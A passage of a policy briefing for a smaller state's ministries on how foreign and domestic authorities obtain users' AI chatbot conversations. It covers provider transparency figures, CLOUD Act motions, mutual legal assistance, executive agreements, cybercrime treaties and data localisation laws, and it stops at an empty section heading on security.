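A raw count is of little use for one country, so the official should divide it by the number of users. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in November 2025, and its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million in February. That gives 0.09 content requests per million users in the second half of 2025 and 0.16 in the first half of 2026. Non-content requests rose from 0.28 to 0.69 per million. The number of users grew by only about an eighth over that time, so most of the increase in requests came from investigators asking more often.

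Accounts are a better unit than requests because one request can cover several accounts. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or 1.12 for every content request it received. At the same ratio, OpenAI would have disclosed content from about 164 accounts in response to the 146 requests of early 2026, or 0.18 accounts per million users.

At that rate, if the ministry's country has a million weekly ChatGPT users, OpenAI would hand over the chats of one of them every two or three years. The same calculation for non-content requests gives nearly two accounts a year. If 2,000 nurses use ChatGPT, the chance that a government obtains any of their chats in a given year is about 1 in 1,400.

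This estimate assumes that users everywhere are equally likely to be the subject of an order. American police mostly investigate crimes with some American connection, so the true rate for an ordinary user abroad is probably lower. The rate is higher, by an unknown amount, for people who interest a foreign government.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic reported no government requests for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests covering eight accounts and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests and provided data for seven. It received another seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts, a category missing from OpenAI's table. These numbers are too small to show a trend or give a reliable rate. They were still the latest request figures on the company's transparency hub when Anthropic (2026) updated it on 23 July,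 although the hub already had figures for banned accounts up to June.

Google has long broken its figures down by country, which would help the official a lot. But the figures cover Google accounts as a whole, so requests for Gemini chats are counted together with requests for Gmail and search histories.

Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* also combines all of the company's services, but it is still the best guide to the head office's regional cloud because Microsoft counts business customers separately. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 27,412 law enforcement requests about consumers and 190 about enterprise customers, a group that includes governments.

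Microsoft disclosed data in response to 94 of those 190 requests. It disclosed content in 45 cases, 31 of them to American authorities. Only three of the customers whose content went to American authorities were non-American organisations with data stored outside the United States, and one of those three was in the EU or one of its close trading partners. None of the disclosures involved content that commercial, public-sector or educational customers kept in Azure, the cloud platform through which Microsoft sells AI models.

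This is reassuring for a ministry that buys its model through a regional cloud. Microsoft also tries to send the authorities to the customer first, and it tells the customer unless the law forbids it. But American authorities made 5,587 demands for consumer data in the same period, and 115 were warrants for content stored abroad. So American police do use their power over foreign servers, mostly against individuals.

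### What the counts leave out

OpenAI does not break its main figures down by the user's country or the requesting country, so the official cannot tell whether any of the 84 accounts belonged to a compatriot. EU law requires some of this detail for orders from member states. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports that no such orders arrived in 2025. European police may still have wanted user data, because OpenAI directs most of them to mutual legal assistance, and their requests may then reach the company as Irish or American orders.

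Companies can report national security demands only in ranges, because American law forbids exact figures. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported 0 to 249 demands affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic uses a narrower range of 0 to 99, but it publishes a year late, and its latest figure is for 2024.

The top of a band still gives a maximum. American agencies used national security orders to OpenAI against at most 249 accounts in those six months, when the company had 800 million weekly users. Microsoft reported that fewer than 500 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which includes Section 702, affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts in the first half of 2025, or at least 67 accounts per order. Microsoft counts each of a person's accounts separately, so the number of people is lower. But its figures show how many accounts the agencies cover once a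 service matters to them. An agency could also approach another company on the official's map, such as a cloud host, without adding to OpenAI's count.

OpenAI's government figures also leave out demands made in lawsuits, such as civil subpoenas, which it handles through a separate process. The table therefore does not count the order to give publishers' lawyers 20 million chats, although that order exposed far more conversations than all the warrants in the table.

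Companies also report users to the authorities without any order. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). That is more than the number of requests for content it received in the previous six months. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the referrals by country. It also sent 126,597 reports of suspected child abuse material or child endangerment to an American clearing house in the first half of 2026. OpenAI says these reports can include the illegal content and information about the user, and that the clearing house passes them to police. One user can be the subject of several reports.

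A count of accounts also does not show how much data each one held. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology points out that AI tools connected to a user's email or browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and login credentials. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports his remark from a meeting of the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, academics and campaigners. What a government can obtain depends on whether the company keeps such data and can link it to a user.

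Governments are unlikely to fill these gaps. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, but none in the United States. It asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or chatbots' answers from AI companies. Fifteen replied, but none gave the information (Asare-Kyei, 2026, *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*). Most said they had no such information or no policy on the subject, and London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding any. Some agencies may have had nothing to disclose, since a police force need not keep a separate tally of requests to AI companies.

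The last omission is the effect on people whose chats nobody requests. A nurse who hears about the New York Times case may leave a patient's HIV status out of a prompt and get a worse referral letter, or may stop using the tool. No provider can count this, but the ministry could ask its staff in an anonymous survey what they avoid typing and why.

### Whether a small number means a small risk

On the figures so far, a foreign order is one of the less likely ways for a patient's details to leave a clinic. The odds are 1 in 1,400 a year for the whole nursing staff, so a lost phone or a misaddressed letter is almost certainly a bigger danger. Microsoft's figures also suggest the risk is low. American law has explicitly let police demand data stored abroad since 2018, but in six months they used that power to get content from only three of the company's foreign enterprise customers.

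These odds could change quickly. Content requests to OpenAI nearly doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If they doubled every six months for another two years while the number of users stayed the same, the nurses' odds would be about 1 in 90 a year. There is room for such growth, judging by older services. Governments sent Meta 374,516 requests for user data in the first half of 2025, according to Voronoi. Meta has roughly four times as many users as ChatGPT, but received more than a hundred times as many requests per user as OpenAI did a year later.

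The more serious objection is that an average describes people whom nobody has singled out. An intelligence agency could target an official preparing for the drug-price talks, and it would need only that one account. The ministry might never find out. Courts attached secrecy orders to 32% of the American legal demands that Microsoft received in the second half of 2025, and US law never allows a company to reveal an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. An order in 2028 could also obtain a chat from 2026 that the user never deleted.

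The official should therefore tell the minister that, for routine clinical work, the risk from police orders is low and the estimate above can stand until the next reports. The official should also say that the published figures cannot show that the risk is low for negotiations, intelligence and anything else a foreign government would want, and that the ministry should plan as though the power will be used.

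The official should redo the calculation every six months. The official should reconsider the answer for the nurses if the rate per million users doubles again, if a provider stops publishing or falls a full period behind, or if a court approves a search that starts from a prompt and covers many users.

### What to ask providers to publish

Most of what a smaller state needs is already in some company's report.

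| What to publish | Who already publishes something similar |
|---|---|
| Requests by country | Automattic, for EU member states |
| Civil demands, separate from government ones | Cloudflare and Microsoft |
| US demands for foreign business customers' data stored abroad | Microsoft |
| Share of demands with a secrecy order | Microsoft |
| "None" if there were no national security demands | Automattic |
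| Orders that start from a prompt, and the accounts they exposed | None of these companies |
| Referrals to police, by country | None of these companies |

Automattic, which owns the blogging service WordPress.com, lists requests by the country that sent them. The ministry needs the user's country as well, because an American warrant for a Paraguayan's chats would otherwise appear only under the United States. Providers may object that a count of one in a small country could alert a suspect, but they could address that concern by publishing annual totals after a delay.

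Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* separately counts American civil subpoenas, American criminal subpoenas, private demands from abroad and requests under the CLOUD Act. An AI provider that did the same would have to decide how to count an order for a sample of chats. It should report the number of conversations, because the number of accounts they came from may be unknown.

American providers cannot legally give exact figures for national security demands, so there is no point asking for them. But a provider that has received none could say so, as Automattic did by reporting "None" for every half-year from July 2019 to June 2025. Some will refuse, because if they later stopped reporting "None", that would reveal that they had received an order. A provider that reports a band starting at zero has therefore not necessarily received one.

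The request about referrals is the most urgent. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on community safety in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and has promised to include relevant data. A ministry that writes now could ask for the number of referrals by country before the company settles the format. It can also ask its own prosecutors how many requests they have sent to AI providers, how many of those succeeded, and whether any foreign referrals have reached the police.

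## Objecting to an order, and requesting data as a foreign government

If an American warrant for a nurse's account comes to light, the minister will ask whether anyone can contest it. The country's own prosecutors, meanwhile, need a way to get a suspect's chats from an American company.

An executive agreement with the United States lets a country's authorities send orders directly to American providers, and gives those providers a formal ground for contesting some American orders. Only Britain and Australia have one in force, so other governments depend on older and slower methods.

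### Who can contest an American warrant

Section 2703(h) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which the CLOUD Act added, lets a provider ask a court to cancel an American order for content if the order conflicts with certain foreign laws. The provider normally has 14 days from receiving the order to file this request, called a motion to quash. Neither the user nor the user's government can file this motion.

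The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement in force and its own law gives providers similar opportunities to object. If the ministry's country forbade OpenAI to disclose medical conversations but had no agreement, OpenAI could not use this motion to protect a nurse's chats from disclosure.

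The judge can cancel or narrow the order only if disclosure really would make the provider break the foreign law and the interests of justice favour the objection. In deciding what justice requires, the judge considers:

- American interests, including the investigators' need for the data
- the foreign government's interest in preventing disclosure
- the penalties the provider could face abroad
- the customer's location, nationality and connection to the United States
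- the provider's ties to the United States
- how important the data is to the investigation
- whether investigators could get it in time by a less harmful method
- the interest of any third country for which the Americans are collecting the evidence

The law gives these factors no weights, so the result is hard to predict. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), an account of two workshops by an Atlantic Council research group with funding from Microsoft, makes the same criticism of the EU's procedure for such conflicts. While the judge decides, the provider must keep the data but usually does not have to hand it over.

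An agreement also lets a provider tell a designated office of the partner country's government when an American order seeks the content of one of that country's nationals or residents, even if a secrecy order stops the provider from telling the user. This may be more useful than the motion, because a government has to know about an order before it can object to it.

But section 2523 of the U.S. Code requires a country that wants an agreement to lift any restriction that would stop providers answering valid American orders. This weakens the motion, because the country gives up most of the laws a provider could cite in one. That probably leaves only a small set of conflicts outside the agreement, such as orders about minor offences.

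### The older test for conflicts with foreign law

The CLOUD Act left the judge-made rules in place for every other conflict. These rules rest on comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another's laws and interests. They cover account data as well as content, and they apply even if the foreign country has no agreement with the United States.

The leading case is a 1987 Supreme Court decision about a plane crash in Iowa. The French manufacturers refused to produce documents because a French statute made it a crime to hand them over. The Court held that the statute did not take away an American judge's power to order disclosure. The judge should consider how important and specific the request is, whether the documents originated in the United States, whether they can be obtained another way, and how disclosure or refusal would harm each country's interests. Justice Harry Blackmun,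 who dissented in part, warned that American judges would tend to favour American interests.

A 2019 case suggests that Blackmun was right to worry. American prosecutors investigating North Korea's finances demanded records from three Chinese banks. The banks argued that Chinese law forbade disclosure, and the Chinese government urged the Americans to use the two countries' legal assistance treaty. A federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless upheld fines of $50,000 a day, partly because earlier treaty requests to China had produced little.

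Judging from these cases, a smaller state that wants American judges to respect its treaty procedure should answer American requests quickly and record how long each one takes. It should also enforce its secrecy laws, because American judges have often discounted the French statute on the grounds that France hardly ever prosecutes anyone under it.

### What a government without an agreement can do

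The ministry first has to find out about the order. OpenAI commits to notifying a user before it discloses their data unless the law forbids this, and to notifying them later once a secrecy order expires. The notice goes to the nurse, so the ministry should tell staff to forward any notice to its lawyers the same day.

The lawyers can then write to OpenAI, naming the law that disclosure would break and the penalty for breaking it. OpenAI needs these details to raise comity in court, and only it knows the full terms of the order. It may decide not to raise comity, since the American judge can fine it and the ministry's country probably can't.

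The government can also submit a brief as a friend of the court, meaning an outsider with something useful to tell the judges. In *Microsoft v. U.S.*, Ireland told the appeals court that it would quickly consider a treaty request for the Dublin emails. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a member of the European Parliament, also filed a brief supporting Microsoft, according to Judge Susan Carney's opinion. Microsoft won, but the court based its decision on the wording of the old statute. A government can submit such a brief only if the case is public.

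A diplomatic note has the least legal force, and American diplomats will now have a reply ready for one that attacks the CLOUD Act in general. On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent them a cable telling them to challenge foreign policies based on objections to the Act. They have until 19 December to raise the matter, according to International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026). Julian Ardent (2026) of EconoTimes, summarizing a Reuters report, adds that the cable mentions debates in Malaysia as well as French and EU rules. A note about one order is harder to dismiss, especially if it cites a specific law and offers to handle a treaty request within weeks.

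The ministry is in a better position with its head office's claims. The US Justice Department has a policy meant to leave businesses and other organisations more control over data they keep with cloud companies. Jennifer Daskal, a lawyer in private practice who was a senior security official at the White House, proposes in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (2026) that Congress write this policy into law. If prosecutors approached the ministry itself, it could object in its own name. It could also claim the immunity that American courts generally grant to foreign states, though it is unclear how far that protects a ministry's files on a commercial cloud.

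### Getting a suspect's chats through mutual legal assistance

The prosecutor in Asunción now wants a fraud suspect's ChatGPT conversations. The ordinary route is mutual legal assistance:

1. The prosecutor asks OpenAI to preserve the account, and renews the request after 90 days.
2. Paraguay's central authority for such requests sends the case to the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. Paraguay can rely on the Budapest Convention, because both countries are parties.
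3. American lawyers check whether the facts would justify a warrant, and return the request if they would not.
4. An American prosecutor applies to a federal judge for the warrant and serves it on OpenAI.
5. American officials review the chats and send them to Asunción.

Many requests get stuck at the third step. Paraguayan law may not use the standard of probable cause, so the request has to explain why evidence of the fraud is likely to be in this particular account. If the prosecutor also needs the suspect's name or login records, he or she should request them separately, because the standard for those is lower.

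The ten-month average quoted earlier was published in 2013 by a review group that President Obama appointed. Newer averages are hard to find, but there is little reason to expect a shorter wait now. CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* describes how the popularity of American internet services overwhelmed the office that handles the requests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* acknowledges that a sharp rise in requests for electronic evidence has slowed the department's responses.

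OpenAI's two preservation periods add up to 180 days, about four months less than the average request takes, so chats that a suspect deletes could be lost while the American authorities are still reviewing the request. The Budapest Convention addresses this problem by letting a party ask for preservation through a network of contact points that operates day and night. The other country must then keep the data for at least 60 days and, once the formal request arrives, until it has decided on that request.

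A country outside the convention can still send a letter rogatory, a formal request from one court to another, but this is usually slower. Small and distant states can join the convention, though joining takes time. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026, and another 13 countries had been invited to join, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

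### Asking OpenAI directly

The prosecutor can also write to OpenAI, which accepts some foreign orders if they would bind a local company. In practice this works mostly for account data, because the Stored Communications Act probably stops OpenAI from giving foreign governments the chats themselves.

OpenAI normally tells the user before disclosing data, and its policy does not specify whether a Paraguayan secrecy order would prevent this. Before sending a request, the prosecutor should therefore get such an order from a judge and ask OpenAI whether it will respect the order.

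The Act's emergency exception for content covers only disclosure to American agencies, so if someone's life is at risk, foreign police should contact the FBI's office at the American embassy as well as OpenAI.

### What an executive agreement requires

To certify an agreement, the US Attorney General must find, with the Secretary of State's approval, that the other country's law robustly protects privacy and civil liberties. The criteria include the rule of law, fair trials, free expression, a ban on torture, clear rules on who may seek data, and independent oversight of those who do. The country also needs adequate cybercrime laws, which it can show by joining the Budapest Convention. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement. Courts cannot review the Attorney General's decision, but the Attorney General must review it every five years.

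The foreign orders must concern serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and rest on "articulable and credible facts". A court or other independent authority must be able to review them. The orders cannot target Americans or anyone in the United States, and the US government can refuse to apply the agreement to any order.

The agreement removes the American ban on disclosure but does not require providers to comply, so a provider with no assets in Paraguay could still refuse.

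| Partner | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Signed in October 2019, in force since October 2022, since renewed |
| Australia | Signed in December 2021, in force since January 2024 |
| European Union | Talks announced in 2019, resumed in 2023, now frozen |
| Canada | Talks since March 2022, now stalled |

The Justice Department's page lists no other partners. Even with two of its closest allies, the United States took between two and three years to bring a signed agreement into force.

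Participants in the DFRLab workshops said the European talks were well advanced until the American administration changed in 2025. They blamed the wider political quarrel, including Washington's demands for Greenland, and thought the main obstacle was that the United States had lost interest. Daskal suggests amending the law to explicitly allow agreements with bodies like the EU, a change that could also help regional groups of smaller states.

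In Canada, critics oppose the agreement itself. *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (2025), from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, argues that the agreement would greatly extend the reach of American police and that the United States recognises no human rights obligations beyond its borders. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026), from Balsillie Papers, recommends suspending the talks until Canada can secure stronger safeguards than Britain and Australia have.

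### How Britain and the United States have used theirs

In the first two years of the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act agreement, Britain sent American providers 20,142 requests, while the United States sent British providers 63. The figures come from a Justice Department report cited in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025). The imbalance is unsurprising, because few British companies hold data about people around the world.

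All but 37 of the British requests were made under a surveillance law, mostly for wiretaps, which mutual legal assistance cannot provide. The other 37 were production orders for stored data, the kind that would obtain a saved ChatGPT conversation. The agreement clearly helps Britain listen to calls and messages, but these requests are little evidence of how well it would work for chatbots. Britain also kept sending treaty requests at the same rate as before.

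British authorities credited the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024, but did not disclose what share of the requests produced anything useful. The Balsillie report cites the numbers as evidence of large-scale surveillance "without individualized judicial authorization". This goes too far, because British interception warrants normally need a judicial commissioner's approval, and the CLOUD Act requires every order to have a specific target. The volume and secrecy of the requests are still a concern, especially for a country with weaker oversight than Britain's.

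In return for such an agreement, a smaller state would have to let American authorities send orders directly to its own companies, possibly including the firm that runs the hospital's local model. Britain's agreement stops the United States from using it to get information about people in Britain, and a smaller state should insist on the same clause. The clause would protect patients from orders sent to the local firm, but not from an ordinary American warrant to OpenAI.

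### Two cybercrime treaties that are not ready

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would let a prosecutor ask a provider in another member country directly for subscriber information, such as a name and address. If the provider refused or did not answer within 30 days, the prosecutor could turn to the government of the provider's country. Requests for login records would also go through governments, by a faster procedure than today's. Outside emergencies, the protocol would do little to speed up requests for chats.

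The Second Additional Protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and has four. eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* lists Serbia and Japan as the first two, and Hungary and Costa Rica followed in 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. Paraguay signed in 2024 and could bring the protocol into force by ratifying it. Even then, the protocol will not help anyone get data from OpenAI in San Francisco until the United States, which has signed it, also ratifies it.

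The UN Convention against Cybercrime has more signatures but is further from being useful. Croatia became the 80th signatory in July 2026, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026), and Lithuania signed in September (Lrytas, 2026). The treaty takes effect once it has 40 parties, and signing alone does not make a state a party. It provides for legal assistance, extradition and the exchange of electronic evidence for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so it could in principle cover chats.

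Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the UN Cybercrime Convention was still untested in late November 2026, and that states had not agreed what part outside organisations may play in its conference. The United States did not sign the convention at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in 2025. A smaller state could use the treaty to exchange evidence with its neighbours, but it should not expect a new way to get data from American AI companies.

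### Belgium and Brazil send their own orders

Some countries have demanded data directly from foreign companies without waiting for treaties. Belgium's prosecution of Yahoo grew out of a 2007 fraud investigation. Prosecutors asked the company in California to identify the users of several email accounts. Yahoo, which had no office in Belgium, told them to use mutual legal assistance. After several contradictory rulings, Yahoo's conviction became final in December 2015. The evidence that it did business in Belgium was its yahoo.be address, use of local languages and local advertising.

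In 2012, Skype, then based in Luxembourg, gave Belgian investigators some account data but did not carry out an order to intercept a suspect's calls, which it said was technically impossible. The calls were never recorded. A Belgian court fined Skype €30,000 in 2016, and the country's highest court upheld the ruling in 2019.

Belgium established the principle that a company serving people in a country must obey that country's courts, and the EU's e-Evidence Regulation now writes a similar one into law. But the prosecutions were a poor way to get evidence. The Yahoo case took eight years, even though American law allowed the company to hand over the account data. If Belgium had ordered it to hand over chats, complying could have broken American law.

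Brazil's internet law of 2014 applies to foreign companies that serve people in Brazil. An association of technology companies asked the Supreme Court to confirm that the procedure for requesting data under the country's treaty with the United States was valid, hoping this would stop judges from sending orders directly to providers. In February 2023 the court unanimously upheld the treaty but held that judges could also send direct orders.

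This ended the argument in Brazil's courts, where judges can pressure a provider's local subsidiary with fines. It did not change American law, so a provider may still have to choose which country to disobey. Disobeying Brazil is expensive because it has more than 200 million people and many providers have offices there. A smaller state could pass the same law and win the same ruling but have no local subsidiary to fine.

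A smaller state can still benefit from a modest domestic law that sets clear rules for ordering local companies to produce data. Such a law would meet OpenAI's condition for direct requests without claiming authority over foreign companies.

| Route | Who can use it | Speed | What it obtains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Countries with a treaty, or parties to the Budapest Convention | About ten months on an old average | Chats and account data | The chats disappear during the wait |
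| Executive agreement | Britain and Australia | No published average | Chats and account data | Local companies open to US orders |
| Direct request to OpenAI | Any government agency | OpenAI decides | Mostly account data | OpenAI alerts the suspect |
| Second Protocol | Nobody yet | 30 days for a direct request | Mostly account data | The US never ratifies |
| UN convention | Countries that ratify, once in force | Untested | Chats and account data | Abusive requests from other members |
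| Unilateral order | Any country, but it works best with a large market | Years if the provider resists | Whatever the provider concedes | Conflict with US law |

For now, the prosecutor in Asunción should ask for preservation on the first day, request the account data from OpenAI directly, and start the treaty request for the chats without waiting for the company's reply. If requests keep coming back for more facts, the ministry of justice should train a few specialists to draft them. If the preservation period is about to end without an answer, the central authority should call Washington.

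### Faster access for abusive governments

Privacy and human rights groups object that all of these shortcuts also help governments that persecute their citizens. Mutual legal assistance is slow, but it requires an American judge to approve a foreign police force's request for chats. An executive agreement removes that review for people outside the United States and relies instead on the Attorney General's assessment of the requesting country as a whole.

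The UN convention has no such entrance test. A country that punishes blasphemy or homosexuality with four years in prison could call it a serious crime and ask other members for evidence. Those members may refuse a request that they believe aims to punish someone for their religion or political opinions, but this protection depends on the official who handles the request. Governments will meet in January to consider negotiating a protocol to the convention. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) sees this as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

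Defenders of executive agreements reply that without them, governments that cannot get evidence lawfully may pass laws forcing companies to store data locally or weaken their security. Salgado (2025), in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, told Congress that conditionally easing the American restrictions can be "a strategic choice that serves national interests". A government has to meet human rights standards before it gets access, which gives it a reason to improve. Salgado used to run Google's handling of police requests, so he knows both the pressure companies face and how a clear rule helps them.

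So far the evidence for this reply is thin. Britain and Australia already had independent courts and close ties to Washington, so their agreements are not evidence that the offer improves other countries' laws. Britain's agreement also did not prevent the kind of demand it was supposed to discourage. The British government tried to make Apple remove end-to-end encryption from iPhone backups, and Daskal writes that it used the agreement to support the demand, although the CLOUD Act bars agreements from creating duties to decrypt. The argument that conditions are better than none is still sound, but it supports agreements with strict terms and real reviews. A review every five years is slow if a government turns abusive in the second year.

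The ministry should raise the same objection at home. The nurses' chats may mention abortions, HIV or drug use, and a faster route for domestic prosecutors would give them access to those chats too. Before the justice ministry seeks such a route, the health ministry should ask for a law that requires a judge's approval for every order for chats, notice to the user once secrecy is no longer necessary, and a published annual count of these orders. It should also ask for a stricter test when the chats contain medical information.

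## Deciding whether to require that data stay in the country

The justice ministry wants a law requiring AI providers to keep the country's chats within its borders, because getting a suspect's chats from the United States can take ten months. The health minister supports the bill in the hope that American courts cannot reach patients' details on a server in the capital. Whether the law would help either ministry depends on what it requires and who runs the servers.

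### What a localisation law can require

People use "data localisation" for anything from a duty to keep a copy at home to a ban on sending data abroad.

| Form | What the law requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Data can be anywhere if the authorities can get it | Denmark, for accounting records since 2015 |
| Local copy | One copy stays at home and others can go abroad | Sweden, for accounting records |
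| Local storage | Data stays at home, with set exceptions | Rwanda, for personal data unless the regulator authorises storage abroad |
| Local storage and processing | The computers that work on the data must be at home too | Saudi Arabia, for public-sector data in the cloud |
| Conditions on transfers | Data can leave if it will have enough protection | Nigeria, for personal data |

Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) use similar categories in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The categories are useful, but officials should also read the laws themselves, because the paper can overstate what a law requires. It describes a 2019 Indonesian regulation as covering all data, although only public bodies have a duty to keep data in Indonesia and most private companies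 can use servers abroad.

Countries often combine several forms of this requirement. Nigeria's guidelines require local storage of government data, while its 2023 data protection law lets personal data leave the country under certain conditions.

In the latest count, the OECD (2026) found that 46 of 129 countries required companies to store at least some data locally in 2025, nearly double the number a decade earlier. Counts of laws vary more because researchers define localisation differently. Del Giovane and colleagues counted only explicit requirements and found 96 in 40 countries in early 2023. More than two-thirds of these requirements banned the data from leaving. *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) lists 106 local processing rules, 44 local storage rules and 141 sets of conditions on transfers in the 146 countries it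 covers.

Few of these laws were written for AI chats. Only 14% of the measures in the OECD paper targeted personal data, and 4% targeted health data. Most of the others covered business, financial, public-sector or telecoms data, so experience with these laws is a limited guide to what would happen if a smaller state applied one to ChatGPT.

### Conditions on transfers and adequacy decisions

The mildest way to control data leaving the country is to set conditions on transfers. One such condition is an adequacy decision, an official finding that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there. Nigeria's data protection commission makes these decisions. Thailand considers whether the other country's laws match its own standards and whether a dedicated authority enforces them. Among very small states, Seychelles requires adequate protection in the destination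 country and approval from its Information Commission, and Vanuatu adopted a similar rule in 2025 that requires a minister's approval.

Where no adequacy decision exists, many laws let companies rely on contract terms that the regulator has approved. This helps a small regulator that may not have the staff to study dozens of foreign legal systems. It could also recognise countries that the EU has found adequate, although the EU's decision on the United States covers only companies that have joined a specific scheme.

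Transfer conditions do little against an American warrant, because they apply when data leaves the country and the warrant arrives later. Even the EU has struggled with this. Its highest court struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance, and many companies kept sending data under standard contracts. These contracts can still oblige a provider to challenge unlawful orders and to tell the customer about any order where the law allows.

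### Whether a server at home stops a foreign order

Suppose parliament requires OpenAI to keep a copy of the country's chats in the capital, and OpenAI agrees. Prosecutors could then ask a judge to order the company running the servers to hand over a suspect's chats, and police could enforce the order in person. Tax inspectors have long required firms to keep their accounts in the country for the same reason.

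However, if OpenAI encrypted the chats and kept the key in San Francisco, the police would seize disks they couldn't read. OpenAI might also argue that the American ban on giving chats to foreign governments applied to the copy in the capital. The prosecutors would have more power to pressure the company, but they might still need its cooperation.

The copy would do nothing for the health minister, because an American prosecutor could get the original from OpenAI as before.

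A stricter bill could ban copies abroad, so that the data was stored only in the capital. OpenAI would still control the data, and control is the test under American law, so a warrant could require the company to retrieve it. OpenAI could at least cite the ban when contesting the warrant, but American judges have often enforced orders that conflict with foreign law.

The result changes only if no American company can retrieve the data. A location rule sometimes achieves this by accident. Geist's *The Global Battle for Data Control* discusses the US government's 2026 report on foreign trade barriers, in which American officials object to two Bolivian decrees. The decrees require public bodies to store non-public government data in Bolivia by 2030, which the officials say effectively bars American cloud companies from the business. While that remains true, the companies can't be ordered to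 produce the data. But if one of them opened or bought a data centre in Bolivia, public bodies could move their files there without breaking the rule, and an American warrant could then reach the files.

France instead restricts who can control the provider. Its SecNumCloud standard for cloud companies that handle sensitive government data requires them to be at least 61% EU-owned and immune from non-EU laws. A Canadian proposal for government purchasing would similarly exclude providers that foreign laws could force to give access to data without Canada's consent. A smaller state can copy the wording, but it also needs a company that can provide the service and is either domestic or from a country it trusts.

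Moving chats out of the United States might remove a safeguard against American intelligence agencies. Under Section 702, a court must approve the agencies' procedures, though these protect foreigners only weakly. When the agencies hack or tap systems abroad to spy on foreigners, they generally act under a presidential order and don't need a court's approval. A server in the smaller state would have to be secure enough to keep them out.

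### What localisation costs

The most detailed cost estimates are in *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization. Its 2022 online survey received 85 full responses from businesses in 32 economies. On average, firms expected that having to keep a local copy of data would raise their data management costs by 16%, or by about 55% if the law also banned transfers abroad.

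The second figure is much less reliable than it looks. Del Giovane and colleagues, who used the same survey, explain that the calculation assigned a cost increase of 500% to any firm that said it would stop operating. About 8% of respondents, or roughly seven firms, said so. Since 8% of 500 is 40, about 40 of the 55 percentage points seem to come from the 500% assumed for those seven firms. Around 30% of respondents did not know what localisation would cost them.

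Data management is also a small part of most firms' spending. The economists estimated that local storage would raise total costs by less than 0.4% in each of the 14 sectors they reported.

They then put the survey results into a model of world trade to estimate what would happen if every country changed its rules at once.

| If every country | Change in world GDP |
|---|---|
| Removed its localisation rules | +0.18% |
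| Required local storage but allowed transfers | Loss of less than 0.1% |
| Required local storage and banned transfers in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.5% |
| Did the same in every sector | About −4.5% |

According to the model, low-income economies would gain more than 1% of GDP if localisation rules disappeared. The best results came from allowing transfers with safeguards, which would raise world GDP by 1.77% if every country adopted them, partly because customers would trust foreign firms more. The model does not include any such trust benefit for localisation, or any value for avoiding foreign legal orders.

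The model's results are a good reason to prefer requiring a local copy over banning transfers, and a narrow ban over a general one. They are a poor guide to what one smaller state would lose by keeping its hospital records in the country, because none of the model's scenarios has a single country acting alone.

Japan, which paid for the 2023 OECD paper, has campaigned internationally for freer data flows. Larger estimates come from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that receives money from technology companies. According to Help Net Security's *Data-localization policies are spreading rapidly around the world*, the foundation calculated that a one-point rise in a country's score on its data restrictiveness index cuts gross trade output by 7%. The result is hard to apply to a particular bill because the index is based on general OECD data about market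 regulation.

Interviews may be better evidence about smaller states than the models are. Del Giovane and colleagues consulted 11 companies, mostly based in G7 countries. Payment firms said they would pay for localisation in large markets but might leave smaller ones or stop investing there. Companies have an interest in saying this, but it is plausible because a data centre costs about the same to build whether it serves one million people or fifty million.

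### Security and the state's own surveillance

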